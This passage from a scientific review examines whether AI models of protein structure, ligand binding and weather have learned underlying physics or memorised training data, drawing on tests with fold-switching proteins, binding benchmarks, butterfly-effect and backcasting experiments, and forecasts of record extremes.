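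The models also placed ligands correctly in pockets they had predicted with the wrong shape. In 19 of the measured structures, part of the Mac1 backbone was twisted, and in 20 a large loop had opened. AlphaFold 3 predicted 4 of the twisted shapes and none of the open ones. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned patterns of interaction rather than the underlying physics. They also note that contacts within the crystals may have helped to stabilise the unusual shapes, and the models had no information about those contacts.

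Predicting a ligand's position is of little use if the molecule does not bind. All the Mac1 ligands with measured structures bind, so Kim and colleagues used three other proteins to test whether the models can recognise molecules that don't. Earlier projects had used docking to select molecules for these proteins, then tested them in the laboratory. The table gives the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen binder above a randomly chosen non-binder, where 50% is no better than guessing.

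| Protein | Binders / molecules tested | DOCK3.7 score | Boltz-2 affinity | AlphaFold 3 confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ₂ receptor | 201 / 506 | 79% | 84% | 56% |
| AmpC β-lactamase | 247 / 1,293 | 77% | 68% | 61% |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 205 / 541 | about 71% | about 71% | 46% |

AlphaFold 3's confidence score estimates whether a predicted position is accurate, so it is unsurprisingly a poor indicator of whether a molecule binds. On Mac1, where every ligand did bind, the score was a fairly good guide to which positions were right. The comparison may favour docking because the projects used docking to choose the molecules, although they deliberately included some with poor docking scores. Docking is also about ten thousand times faster.

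### Unfamiliar receptors and predicted affinities

Zhang and colleagues tested Boltz-1x, the version with physics-inspired steering, on G protein-coupled receptors (GPCRs), a family of cell-surface receptors. They used 253 human complexes from receptor families absent from the model's training data. The model predicted the part of the receptor that crosses the cell membrane very well, with a median error of 1.25 ångströms. But its top-ranked prediction put the ligand within 2.5 ångströms of the right position in only 37% of cases.

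Here too, the errors were not clearly related to similarity to the training data. Zhang and colleagues had excluded the familiar receptor families, which may have made a trend harder to see, and they compared receptors and ligands separately rather than comparing positions. Their results with Boltz-2 are easier to interpret. That model's training data included 73 of the 253 complexes, and most of its improvement over the earlier model was on those. The difference on the other 180 was not statistically significant. This agrees with the comparison of the two models in Runs N' Poses.

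The team also tested whether physics-based docking programs could correct the 84 cases in which Boltz had placed the ligand in roughly the right location but not in the right position. They first docked the ligand with the receptor held fixed and, where that failed, used a method that lets the receptor move. This produced a good position among the top five results in 45 cases. Most of the team works at Schrödinger, which sells the software used for this step, but the results are still good evidence that many predicted receptors were accurate enough to allow the correct position and that Boltz had failed to find it.

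Predicted affinities are harder to assess because the results depend on the comparison used. For 202 of the Mac1 ligands, Boltz-2's predictions had a correlation of 0.6 with measured potency, the best of the methods that Kim and colleagues tried. Yet the predictions were off by an average of 1.19 powers of ten, mostly because Boltz-2 overestimated potency. Guessing the average potency for every ligand would have given an error of only 0.68. A linear correction fitted to the measurements reduced Boltz-2's error to 0.54. The model was therefore much better at ranking the ligands than at predicting their actual potency.

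Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of AI Methods in Drug Discovery*, tested Boltz-2 on a much larger scale, with 16,780 compounds for the viral enzyme 3CLPro and 21,702 for the human enzyme TNKS2. Its predicted affinities correlated weakly to moderately with those from a physics-based method, but there was no significant correlation for the top 100 compounds. Even a fairly good method would have trouble ranking the best compounds, because their affinities are similar. The reference values were also calculations, so some of the disagreement may come from errors in them. Still, choosing among the best candidates is an important part of drug discovery, and these results give no evidence that Boltz-2 can do it alone.

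### Proteins with two shapes

Most proteins have one main folded shape, so a network that has learned how proteins fold will usually give the same answer as one that has learned which shapes go with which sequences. Fold-switching proteins can help tell these networks apart, because one sequence takes two quite different shapes. In the bacterial protein RfaH, a well-studied example, one end is a bundle of helices until the protein binds to RNA polymerase (the enzyme that copies genes into RNA) and a particular stretch of DNA. That end then refolds into a sheet.

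Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, tested AlphaFold on 92 proteins that switch between two shapes, both probably in its training data. They used AlphaFold 3 and several versions of AlphaFold 2, including two methods that vary the alignment of related sequences to get more diverse predictions. One of these, AF-cluster, sorts the related sequences into small groups and makes a separate prediction from each.

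No single method found both shapes often. AF-cluster did so for 18 proteins and AlphaFold 3 for 7, even when the researchers included as many of the protein's binding partners as they could. Together, more than 280,000 predictions from all the methods gave both shapes for 32 of the 92 proteins, or 35%. For seven proteins outside the training data, about 280,000 further predictions gave both shapes for only one, the protein most similar to the familiar version of RfaH.

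The result for the seven proteins is weaker evidence than the number of predictions suggests. Five of the seven were relatives of RfaH, and researchers have not established that a sixth, BCCIPα, switches between shapes. BCCIPα has a very different shape from a close relative, and AlphaFold predicted the relative's shape for it. That error is important, but it is different from failing to predict that a protein switches.

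AlphaFold's confidence scores tended to be higher for the wrong shapes. Of all the AF-cluster predictions, 30% matched neither of a protein's measured shapes, compared with nearly 70% of those ranked highest for confidence. AF-cluster found the less common shape for 18 proteins, but only 7 remained when Chakravarty and colleagues kept just the high-confidence predictions. Someone looking for an unknown second shape would therefore have no reliable way to pick it out.

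The clearest evidence of memorisation comes from the switching part of RfaH. Chakravarty and colleagues gave AlphaFold 2 this part's sequence without any related sequences, and ran the network only once per attempt, with no chance to refine its first guess. It predicted the bundle of helices in all 25 attempts. In the laboratory, this part folds into a sheet when it is on its own. The helices are stable only next to the rest of the protein, as in the structure that AlphaFold 2 probably saw in training. AlphaFold 2 seems to have learned the helical shape without learning that it depends on the rest of the protein.

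### Retraining without the second shape

If AlphaFold predicts a protein's second shape because that shape was in its training data, a version trained without that shape should fail to predict it. Patrick Bryant and Frank Noé had already built a suitable network, CFold. It has the same design as AlphaFold 2, but its training data generally included only one shape for each protein that has several.

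Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, ran CFold on eight fold-switching proteins. AlphaFold 2 had predicted both shapes for seven of them. CFold's training data contained the main shape of all eight, but the second shape of only one, an engineered protein. Using full alignments, CFold predicted all nine of the shapes it had trained on and none of the other seven.

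Schafer and Porter then tried several ways of varying the alignments and made between 1,300 and 4,300 predictions for each protein. CFold found one unseen second shape with high confidence, for a version of KaiB, a protein that helps run the daily clock of certain bacteria. The match was approximate and would not have met the stricter standard that Bryant and Noé had used. CFold also produced wrong shapes with higher confidence than right ones. For the engineered protein, an incorrect structure scored 0.82, while the correct second shape scored 0.70.

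CFold also had fewer training structures than AlphaFold 2, which might explain some of the failures. Schafer and Porter think this is unlikely because CFold had more than 50,000 structures, and earlier work found that the same design performs nearly as well with 10,000 as with over 100,000. But that comparison covered ordinary protein structures, and learning about rare behaviour may need more data. The most direct test would be to retrain AlphaFold 2 on everything except these second shapes, which would take a lot of computing power.

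CFold did much better on smaller changes. Lee and Porter (2026), in *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, report that it correctly predicted 57% of the unseen shapes in Bryant and Noé's own tests. Most of these successes involved small or moderate changes, such as two parts of a protein moving relative to each other. CFold can predict some shapes it has never seen, so memorisation can't fully explain its success.

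### The case for a learned energy function

In *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) proposed a more favourable account of AlphaFold 2. A protein generally folds into the shape with the lowest free energy, so predicting that shape involves searching through an astronomical number of possible shapes and judging how good any given one is. In their account, AlphaFold 2 has learned to judge shapes from the sequence alone, and needs the alignment of related sequences mainly for the search. The alignment would get the prediction close to the right shape, and the network would then improve it using a learned energy function.

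Their test takes the search away, by giving AlphaFold 2 a candidate structure to judge:

1. They supply the protein's sequence without any related sequences.
2. They add the candidate as a template, an input normally used for the known structure of a related protein. They remove the template's amino-acid labels and nearly all of its side-chain atoms, so that only its overall shape remains.
3. AlphaFold 2 predicts a structure and gives two confidence scores, pLDDT and pTM.
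4. They combine the two scores with a measure of how closely the prediction matches the candidate:

score = pLDDT × pTM × TM(candidate, prediction)

The TM score measures how similar two structures are, with 1 for a perfect match. This factor is necessary because AlphaFold 2 might discard a poor candidate and report high confidence in a different structure. Removing the amino-acid labels also matters because, in early trials, AlphaFold 2 was overconfident about candidates whose labels closely matched the protein's sequence.

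The test used 133 proteins with thousands of candidates each. On average, the score's ranking of the candidates correlated with their true quality at 0.925, compared with 0.831 for the best specialised neural network and 0.760 for the energy function in Rosetta, a physics-based program. AlphaFold 2 could not have done this simply by recalling the structures from the sequences, because its predictions for these proteins were poor when it had neither a template nor an alignment, with an average TM score of 0.408.

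AlphaFold might still have given high scores to shapes from its training data that it could not reproduce unaided, so the results on new proteins matter more. Roney and Ovchinnikov repeated the test on candidate structures from the blind 2020 CASP contest. Using their score, they selected better candidates than any ranking method entered in the contest did.

They also supplied the missing search by linking two copies of AlphaFold 2, one to propose structures and the other to score them, and repeatedly adjusting the first copy's input to improve the score. For 50 of 123 proteins, this produced clearly better structures than running AlphaFold 2 normally without an alignment. Searching for a higher score should not have helped so often if the network had no useful way to judge shapes. In other cases, the search got stuck on poor structures, which usually had low scores.

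### What kind of energy function it could be

Chakravarty and colleagues applied the same scoring method to 76 fold-switching proteins and got a very different result. They gave AlphaFold 2 both measured shapes of each protein and checked whether it ranked the more stable one higher. It did so half the time, no better than chance.

The two results are compatible, because the second task is much harder. Roney and Ovchinnikov's candidates ranged from nearly correct to badly wrong. Chakravarty and colleagues compared two shapes that the protein does take, and which is more stable often depends on whether the protein is bound to something else. AlphaFold 2 did not receive that information in the ranking test. A function could be very good at recognising well-formed proteins and still fail to identify which of a protein's two well-formed shapes is more stable.

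Roney and Ovchinnikov defined "energy" loosely, as a function that is best near the true structure and generally follows how likely a shape is. They explicitly did not mean a literal free energy. Chakravarty and colleagues conclude that AlphaFold has learned little or nothing about protein thermodynamics. Both groups can be right, provided that nobody takes Roney and Ovchinnikov's claim to mean that AlphaFold can predict how much time a protein spends in each shape.

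Walker, Fujimura and colleagues (2025), in *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins*, suggest where the learned function might go wrong. They studied LC8, a small protein that binds short, flexible segments of many other proteins. AlphaFold 2 predicted that nearly every segment would bind, but its confidence scores separated binders from non-binders fairly well. One set of cut-offs on these scores accepted 5.5% of the non-binders and missed 28.1% of the binders.

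If the scores reflect energy, they should also correlate with how tightly each segment binds. They barely did across all 108 predictions with known affinities, but the correlation was much stronger within groups of similar segments. In one group of 30, a single score accounted for 61% of the variation in affinity. Walker and colleagues conclude that AlphaFold 2 has learned an energy function that is accurate near the energy minima, where most measured structures lie, and inaccurate elsewhere. This is plausible because the training data contain few unstable shapes.

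But the study did not measure energies away from the minima. Walker and colleagues based their conclusion on a comparison of three hypotheses: that AlphaFold 2 only memorised structures, that it learned nature's energy function, or that it learned an inaccurate one. They scored how well each of nine observations fitted each hypothesis and added up the scores. The inaccurate-function hypothesis scored 86 decibels higher than memorisation, or odds of about 400 million to one. A study of one small protein cannot justify that much certainty. The scores were the researchers' own estimates, and several of the observations came from the same affinity data. A network that scored new segments by their resemblance to known binders might also do well within groups of similar segments and poorly across groups.

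Some of the errors do suggest pattern matching. Replacing the three central amino acids of a binding segment with alanine stops it from binding to LC8, but AlphaFold 2 still predicted binding for some of these altered segments, especially when the original was a strong binder. Co-folding models made a similar error when they placed ligands in pockets that had been altered to prevent binding.

### Where the claims conflict

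The researchers disagree more directly about what AlphaFold 2 needs to find a second shape. Hannah Wayment-Steele and colleagues, who developed AF-cluster, argue that the method works because some groups of related sequences carry evolutionary evidence for that shape. Different groups may contain different pairs of positions that mutate together, which would be evidence for different contacts within the folded protein. For RfaH and another fold-switching protein, Mad2, they identified 12 groups of sequences from which AlphaFold 2 predicted a correct shape at least half the time. When they scrambled the alignments to remove the joint mutations, it predicted the correct shapes less often.

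Lee and Porter gave the same 12 groups to CFold, which was not trained on the second shapes of these proteins. None of its 1,200 predictions matched either measured shape. Lee and Porter conclude that AF-cluster depends on structures from AlphaFold 2's training data, and that joint mutations do not explain its success.

Each experiment may explain part of the process. The joint mutations in a small group of sequences may be enough for AlphaFold 2 to produce a shape it learned in training, but not enough for it to predict a new one. This would explain why scrambling the alignments reduced AlphaFold 2's success and why CFold failed with the originals. It would also fit Lee and Porter's finding that AlphaFold 2 can transfer a learned shape to a different sequence. Sa1, one of the seven proteins outside the training data, switches between a bundle of three helices and a shape that combines helices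 with a sheet. AlphaFold 2 normally predicts only the second shape. When researchers aligned Sa1's sequence with that of a relative known to form the bundle, AlphaFold 2 also predicted the bundle.

CFold's successes with smaller changes show that AlphaFold doesn't always need to have seen a second shape, so Lee and Porter go too far if they mean that it always does. For changes as large as those in RfaH and Mad2, the evidence mostly supports them, but it covers few proteins and comes largely from one laboratory, since Porter is an author of all three fold-switching studies. Porter's group also developed a newer method, CF-random, which deliberately uses AlphaFold 2's associations between sequences and training structures. It finds second shapes more reliably than the earlier methods did.

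## Perturbing and reversing AI weather forecasts

Meteorologists can't rerun the atmosphere with one thing changed, but they know from theory and simulations how it should respond to many disturbances. They can add one of these disturbances to the input of an AI weather model and check whether it grows and spreads as expected. AI models have passed several of these tests but have failed to reproduce the butterfly effect. The likely cause of that failure may also help explain why their forecasts are so accurate.

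### Four experiments on Pangu-Weather

Pangu-Weather consists of four separately trained networks, which forecast 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, wanted to know whether it had learned how the atmosphere works or only patterns that keep the forecast error small. They started from an average winter or summer atmosphere, which is smoother than any real day in the training data. The network would normally change this average state a little at each step, so they subtracted that change:

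x(t + 1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f

Here x is the state of the atmosphere, N(x) is the network's forecast from it, x̄ is the average state, and f is an extra push used only in the first experiment. If x starts at x̄ and f is zero, x stays there, so any change must come from the disturbance. Hakim and Masanam expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the training prevented this. In all four experiments, it spread gradually instead.

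The first experiment warmed the tropical air around Indonesia by 0.1°C a day. Work by Taroh Matsuno and Adrian Gill predicts that low-level winds will blow along the equator towards the heated region, and that a rotating wind system will form in each hemisphere near the region's western end. Large waves should then carry the effect towards the poles. Pangu-Weather produced all of this. After 20 days, the height at which the pressure is 500 hectopascals (hPa), about half its value at sea level, had changed by more than 100 metres in places. The response was larger in the winter hemisphere, where the average winds guide such waves better.

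The second experiment began with a patch of low pressure high above the Pacific, east of Japan. Over four days, the disturbance spread to North America. A storm formed at the surface to the east of the original low, as real Pacific storms do, and smaller storms resembling polar lows appeared behind it. When Hakim and Masanam repeated the experiment with the average summer atmosphere, the storms were much weaker and no polar lows formed.

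The third experiment tested how wind adjusts to pressure. Air starts to flow towards low pressure, but in the northern hemisphere the Earth's rotation turns it to the right until it circles the low. Meteorologists call this state geostrophic balance. Hakim and Masanam lowered the 500 hPa height over one region by up to 100 metres without changing the winds, a combination that is unusual outside the tropics.

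| Time | Largest drop in height | Added wind |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 m | None |
| 1 hour | 89 m | About 5 m/s, towards the low |
| 3 hours | 74 m | Up to about 10 m/s, still inward but turning clockwise |
| 6 hours | 58 m | Nearly parallel to the lines of equal height |

The timing is about right, since the Earth's rotation at this latitude turns the swing of a long pendulum by 90 degrees in about nine hours. The low also became shallower as the wind picked up, because the wind gets its energy from the difference in height.

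In the last experiment, Hakim and Masanam placed low-pressure systems of different strengths in the tropical Atlantic. Those weaker than about 5 hPa did not develop, while stronger ones quickly became hurricanes, which fits the view that a hurricane needs a strong enough disturbance to start. Hurricanes get their energy from water vapour, so they also set the humidity to zero for a strong system, which then rapidly decayed.

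These results are hard to explain as recall of similar weather, especially the wind adjustment, in which the network produced a stage of inward flow that balanced weather does not show. Hakim and Masanam did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model, so their tests show that Pangu-Weather gave the right kind of response, but not whether its size was right.

### Ordinary chaos and the butterfly effect

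In an ordinary chaotic system, a small error grows by the same factor in each unit of time. If it starts at size ε and grows at the rate λ, it reaches a size Δ that ruins the forecast after the time

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε)

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz's best-known example, a system of three equations from 1963, has a λ of about 0.91. Making the starting error ten times smaller adds about 2.5 time units to the forecast. We could repeat this without limit, so ordinary chaos makes long forecasts difficult but not impossible.

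The atmosphere is different because it has motions of many sizes, and small ones such as thunderclouds change much faster than large ones. A smaller starting error therefore also grows faster. As an invented example, suppose that an error takes five days to spread from the second-largest size of weather system to the largest, and half as long for each step below that. Then the total time is

5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10 days

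and even near-perfect measurements could not extend the forecast beyond ten days. This fixed limit is the butterfly effect in the strict sense.

In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) added tiny errors to the starting conditions of Pangu-Weather. The errors grew slowly at first, when they should have grown very fast. According to a summary by LMU Munich, the model would greatly overestimate how predictable the atmosphere is.

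Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, tested several leading models and found that none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In some models, tiny errors did not grow quickly at first. In others they did, but only because of numerical noise from rounding. According to Selz and Craig, the fast growth in physics-based simulations begins in areas of convection, where moist air rises and its vapour condenses, and it affects the largest scales after about two weeks.

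### Predicting the past

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that AI models depart from physics in another way, possibly for the same reason. They trained two networks with the same design, based on Pangu-Weather, on the same 40 years of ERA5 data. One learned to predict the atmosphere 24 hours later and the other 24 hours earlier. Applying each network repeatedly extended its predictions further into the future or the past.

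They counted a prediction as skilful as long as its 500 hPa height anomalies (departures from normal for the date) had a correlation of at least 0.6 with the true anomalies. The forecasts were skilful for 9.1 days and the "backcasts" for 6.5 days.

Backcasts should be practically impossible because the atmosphere is dissipative, meaning that friction and mixing constantly wipe out differences. Heat spreading along a metal bar is a simple example. A ripple in the temperature with k waves per unit of length shrinks over time as

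e^(−κk²t)

where κ measures how well the bar conducts heat. If we run the equation backwards, the ripple grows as e^(+κk²t) instead. Halving the width of a ripple makes it grow four times as fast, so the smallest errors soon swamp everything else. Chaotic systems have the same problem. In Lorenz's 1963 system, errors grow at a rate of 0.91 forwards but 14.57 backwards, or 16 times as fast.

The backcasts might have worked only because observations keep correcting ERA5, so it is not a closed system. Hassanzadeh and colleagues therefore repeated the test on PlaSim, a simplified climate model that runs on its equations alone. The backcasts worked there too, although the forecasts stayed skilful for 1.6 to 1.9 times as long as the backcasts, compared with 1.4 times for ERA5.

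This does not break the second law of thermodynamics, because the networks don't run the equations in reverse. They learn which earlier state usually goes with the present one. Suppose that a quantity x decays at the rate a, but small random kicks keep it going:

dx/dt = −ax + noise

Without the noise, the value Δt earlier would have been x·e^(+aΔt), which is larger than x, but with the noise, the best guess from a long record is x·e^(−aΔt), which is smaller. An unusually large value is more likely to come from a recent random kick than to have decayed from an even larger value. The best guess about the future is also x·e^(−aΔt), so the past is exactly as predictable as the future. Weather data that leave out the small, fast motions behave partly like this, because those motions act like random kicks on the large ones.

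Some dissipation still occurs at large scales, which would explain why the backcasts were worse than the forecasts. If so, the gap should be widest in the tropics, where irreversible processes such as rain formation are strongest. In ERA5, forecasts of the 500 hPa height lasted 1.53 times as long as backcasts in the tropics, and 1.35 to 1.39 times as long at middle latitudes. The pattern was the same in PlaSim for most of the variables tested, but not for low-level winds.

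### Training with and without the fast variables

None of these networks showed the butterfly effect, whether they ran forwards or backwards. To find out why, Hassanzadeh and colleagues used a system that they could record completely. Lorenz's system from 1996 has eight slow variables, X, which stand for large-scale weather. Each is linked to 32 fast variables, Y:

dXᵢ/dt = Xᵢ₋₁(Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₂) − Xᵢ + F − (hγ/β) Σⱼ Yᵢ,ⱼ

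dYᵢ,ⱼ/dt = −γβ Yᵢ,ⱼ₊₁(Yᵢ,ⱼ₊₂ − Yᵢ,ⱼ₋₁) − γYᵢ,ⱼ + (hγ/β) Xᵢ

F supplies energy, and the last term in each equation links the slow and fast variables. The terms −Xᵢ and −γYᵢ,ⱼ are friction. Since γ is 10, friction acts ten times as strongly on the fast variables. The fast variables therefore blow up first when we run the equations backwards.

The team trained 12 networks of the same design, half to predict the future and half to predict the past. Some received only the slow variables and others received all of them. Their time steps were 1, 5 or 10 times as long as the numerical solver's. Leaving out the fast variables and using long time steps are both forms of coarse-graining, and real weather models have to do both.

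Like AI weather models, the most coarse-grained networks made accurate forecasts and skilful backcasts, and had no butterfly effect. The networks with all the variables and the shortest steps behaved much more like the true system. Their backcasts blew up, and tiny errors grew very quickly in their forecasts. But these forecasts were about seven times less accurate for the slow variables.

The table shows how fast very small errors grew in the slow variables. The doubling times use the usual conversion of one time unit to about five days of weather.

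| System | Growth rate per time unit | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| True equations | 21.9 | 3.8 hours |
| Network with all variables, shortest step | 26.8 | 3.1 hours |
| Network with slow variables only, shortest step | 3.05 | 27 hours |
| Network with slow variables only, longest step | 2.81 | 30 hours |

Leaving out the fast variables had by far the largest effect on these rates, which is strong evidence that missing data can remove the butterfly effect. This result also counts against two other explanations for why AI models lack the effect. One is that training for a small average error makes them blur together the possible outcomes, but all 12 networks were trained this way and some still had fast error growth. The other is that the models are trained on reanalyses such as ERA5, but the Lorenz data involved no observations.

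### Shorter steps in Pangu-Weather

Hassanzadeh and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the official Pangu-Weather networks. Forecasters normally combine the four networks and take the longest steps they can, but the team ran each one separately. With 24-hour steps, tiny errors grew slowly and the forecasts were skilful for 9.3 days. With 1-hour steps, the forecasts were skilful for only 2.0 days, even though tiny errors grew quickly, first at small scales and then at larger ones, as the butterfly effect requires.

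The team calls this growth "butterfly-like" and does not claim it is the real butterfly effect. The 1-hour network produced more variation at the smallest scales than is physically possible. In physics-based simulations, early growth is fastest in rainy areas, but in the network it was sometimes fastest elsewhere. The network also behaved unphysically near the poles, so the team left out latitudes above 60 degrees when measuring error growth. Rounding noise does not explain the growth, because forecasts with identical starting conditions stayed identical.

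### Why leaving things out may help

In a physics-based model, small motions influence large ones but also pass on their rapidly growing errors. An AI model trained on coarse-grained data can learn the average influence of the small motions without representing them, and so avoid much of the error growth. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think this is a major reason why AI forecasts are so accurate. It may also help explain why older estimates of how much data such forecasting would need were so pessimistic. One estimate was about 10³⁰ years of data, but it assumed a search for a past day that closely matched the present one, while neural networks can learn from many partly similar days.

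The explanation is plausible, but the experiments support it less firmly than they support the one for the missing butterfly effect. A ten-day forecast takes ten steps with the 24-hour Pangu-Weather network and 240 with the 1-hour network, so small errors have many more chances to build up. In the Lorenz system, the network with all the variables was less accurate even after a single step of the shortest length, with an error of 0.038 in the slow variables, compared with 0.0056 for the network that had only those variables. The network with all the variables could in principle have matched the other by ignoring the fast variables, so some of the lost accuracy must come from the difficulty of learning a larger system. Better training might reduce this loss.

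Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that the missing physics is a feature for predicting large-scale weather some days ahead, but a bug for representing how the atmosphere works. Meteorologists also deliberately leave sound waves out of many physics-based models, because simulating them takes a lot of computing time and they hardly affect the weather. But the small, fast motions that AI models miss matter much more, and leaving them out could be a serious problem for emulators that project the climate decades ahead.

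Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, take a similar view. They compare many AI weather models to low-pass filters, which keep large, slow patterns and remove small, fast ones. This helps keep long forecasts stable, so they don't necessarily consider it a defect, but it can also weaken predicted extremes.

### Energy transfer between scales

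Newer AI weather models produce many possible forecasts instead of one, which should make the spread between forecasts more realistic. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) tested whether four of these models also simulate the transfer of energy between scales correctly. At large scales, the atmosphere behaves roughly like a two-dimensional fluid, in which energy moves on balance from small eddies to larger ones.

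The researchers made 50 five-day forecasts with each model from the same day in June 2021. They split the wind energy by scale and measured how it changed:

ΔKE(n, t) = KE(n, t) − KE(n, 0)

Here KE(n, t) is the kinetic energy at time t in waves that fit n times around the globe, so a large n means a small scale. In ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, small scales lost energy and the very largest gained it. All four AI models roughly matched this pattern for waves longer than about 800 kilometres (n below 50), but they differed at smaller scales.

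GenCast and AIFS-ENS, the ensemble version of AIFS, gained energy at small scales when they should have lost it. In FourCastNet 3, the energy at these scales stayed about the same on average. Yet all three had realistic total amounts of energy at each scale, so checking only the amounts would not have revealed the problem. NeuralGCM, a hybrid that calculates the large-scale flow with physical equations and uses a neural network for smaller processes, did lose energy at small scales, but it had too little there to begin with.

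Chen and colleagues hypothesize that random noise may cause the build-up in GenCast and AIFS-ENS. Both models use noise that is uncorrelated from one place to the next, which adds variation at the smallest scales. The results come from a single starting date, and the measure is indirect because energy at small scales can fall without moving to larger ones. NeuralGCM filters out some of its smallest motions to remain stable, which may account for part of its apparent success.

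### Spreading a correction to other variables

A model that has learned how temperature, pressure and wind depend on each other should be able to use a correction to one of them to improve the others. The meteorologist Jule Charney and his colleagues tested this idea in 1969 by repeatedly inserting correct temperatures into a physics-based model, which improved its winds. Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026), in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, ran a similar test on four AI models:

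1. They ran each model for 30 days, long enough for its forecast to lose all resemblance to the real weather.
2. For another 30 days, they replaced the model's temperatures every six hours with those from a reanalysis.
3. They compared the errors in other variables with those of a run that received no corrections.

Temperature affects wind through the height of pressure levels. Warm air takes up more room than cold air, so temperature determines the distance between two pressure levels. Adding up these distances from the ground gives the height of each level, and differences in a level's height between places drive the wind. The table shows how much the corrected temperatures reduced errors at 500 hPa at four latitudes between 2°N and 60°N. A minus sign means the error grew.

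| Model | Height error, all four latitudes | Wind error at 2°N | Wind error, 14°N to 60°N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 66% to 82% | 52% | at least 33% |
| Prithvi WxC | 41% to 68% | 31% | 44% to 52% |
| FourCastNet V2 | 19% to 40% | 6% | 23% to 35% |
| GraphCast | −162% to 5% | −9% | −11% to 15% |

The wind shown is the east–west wind. The corrections improved the forecasts from Aurora, Prithvi WxC and FourCastNet V2. In GraphCast, correct temperatures increased the height errors at three of the four latitudes. Correct winds also raised its temperature error by 41% at 2°N, although they reduced it by 69% at 40°N. Geostrophic balance holds at 40°N but not near the equator, so GraphCast may have learned this balance without learning how tropical weather works.

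GraphCast became unstable when Diggikar and colleagues replaced its temperatures at all 37 levels. By day 60, it predicted a wind of nearly 1,900 metres per second near the South Pole, more than five times the speed of sound. Leaving out the 11 highest levels prevented this, and the table uses that version. The cause of the instability is still unclear.

Each result comes from a single run, so small differences between the models mean little. The run lasted 60 days, but GraphCast's public software covers forecasts of at most ten. Diggikar and colleagues interpret the successes as evidence of learned physical balance, but a network could also use statistical associations to fill in the winds that usually accompany a given temperature pattern. Some of the improvement may come from correcting the average state of a forecast that had drifted for a month. For the same reasons, they go too far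 in claiming to have confirmed Charney's conjecture that temperatures can determine winds at every latitude. The experiments do show that three of the models had learned a useful connection between the variables without having it built in.

### Weather more extreme than the training data

Real record-breaking weather offers another kind of test, because it is by definition outside the range of the local data. In 2025, Y. Qiang Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained versions of the AI model FourCastNet on data from 1979 to 2015, in some cases after removing all tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, which have sustained winds of at least 178 kilometres an hour. They then tested each version on category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, with winds of at least 252 kilometres an hour.

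The version that had seen no strong cyclones could not forecast the category 5 storms accurately, although it was about as good as the full version at forecasting global weather. It had not learned from weak cyclones how strong ones develop. But when the researchers removed strong cyclones in only one ocean basin from the training data, the model kept some skill at forecasting them there, apparently because it had learned from strong cyclones in other oceans.

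The same group found a similar effect in forecasts of the rain that flooded Dubai in April 2024. GraphCast predicted the rain eight days ahead, although the amount was about twice the highest for that region in the training data. The researchers attribute this to "translocation", or learning from similar events elsewhere in the world. They found no sign that the model had extrapolated from weaker events.

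Zhongwei Zhang, Erich Fischer and colleagues compared forecasts of record heat, cold and wind. ECMWF's physics-based model had smaller errors than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi at nearly every lead time. The AI models tended to underestimate how extreme the weather would be, and their errors were larger when it broke the record by more.

Newer models do well on cyclones in general. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) reports that, in forecasts of 178 tropical cyclones, the AI models in operational use had a larger advantage over ECMWF's physics-based ensemble near the cyclones than they did worldwide. This doesn't contradict the earlier results, because a cyclone can be severe without being stronger than those in the training data. Repeating the experiment that removed cyclones from the training data, this time with a newer model, would show whether extrapolation has improved.

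Some errors in cyclone strength also come from the data. Beucler and colleagues point out that ERA5 misjudges cyclone intensity. For Typhoon Saola in 2023, AI models predicted the storm's path fairly well for the first few days, but not its strength. A small additional model used the large-scale conditions in the same forecasts to recover much of the missing skill. The forecasts therefore contained useful information about the storm's strength even though their winds and pressures were wrong.

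Researchers have also begun to use weather models to design storms that have never happened. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They found changes that made it turn towards the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, and gave it a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Simulated storms like this could help with emergency planning. But if an AI model is unreliable for storms stronger than any in its training data, a physics-based model would have to confirm that such a storm is possible.

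### Why the results are so mixed

Even routine forecasts can satisfy one physical law and break another. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) checked ten-day forecasts, one for each day of 2020. The table gives three of its measures at day ten. "Drift in water" is how fast the total water vapour in the air departs from the trend in ERA5. "Finest realistic scale" is the wavelength below which a forecast has less than half the wind energy it should have. "Excess imbalance" is how much further the winds are from geostrophic balance than in ERA5.

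| Model | Drift in water, % per day | Finest realistic scale, km | Excess imbalance, m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's physics-based model | −0.10 | 112 | 0.2 |
| NeuralGCM | 0.02 | 315 | −0.5 |
| Pangu-Weather | −0.27 | 505 | 1.8 |
| GraphCast | 0.18 | 1,127 | 2.1 |
| FuXi | no data | 3,128 | 28.8 |

GraphCast's winds are still close to balance after ten days, but the forecast has lost most of its detail at scales smaller than about 1,100 kilometres. NeuralGCM keeps all the detail that its coarser grid allows, though its winds are slightly too balanced.

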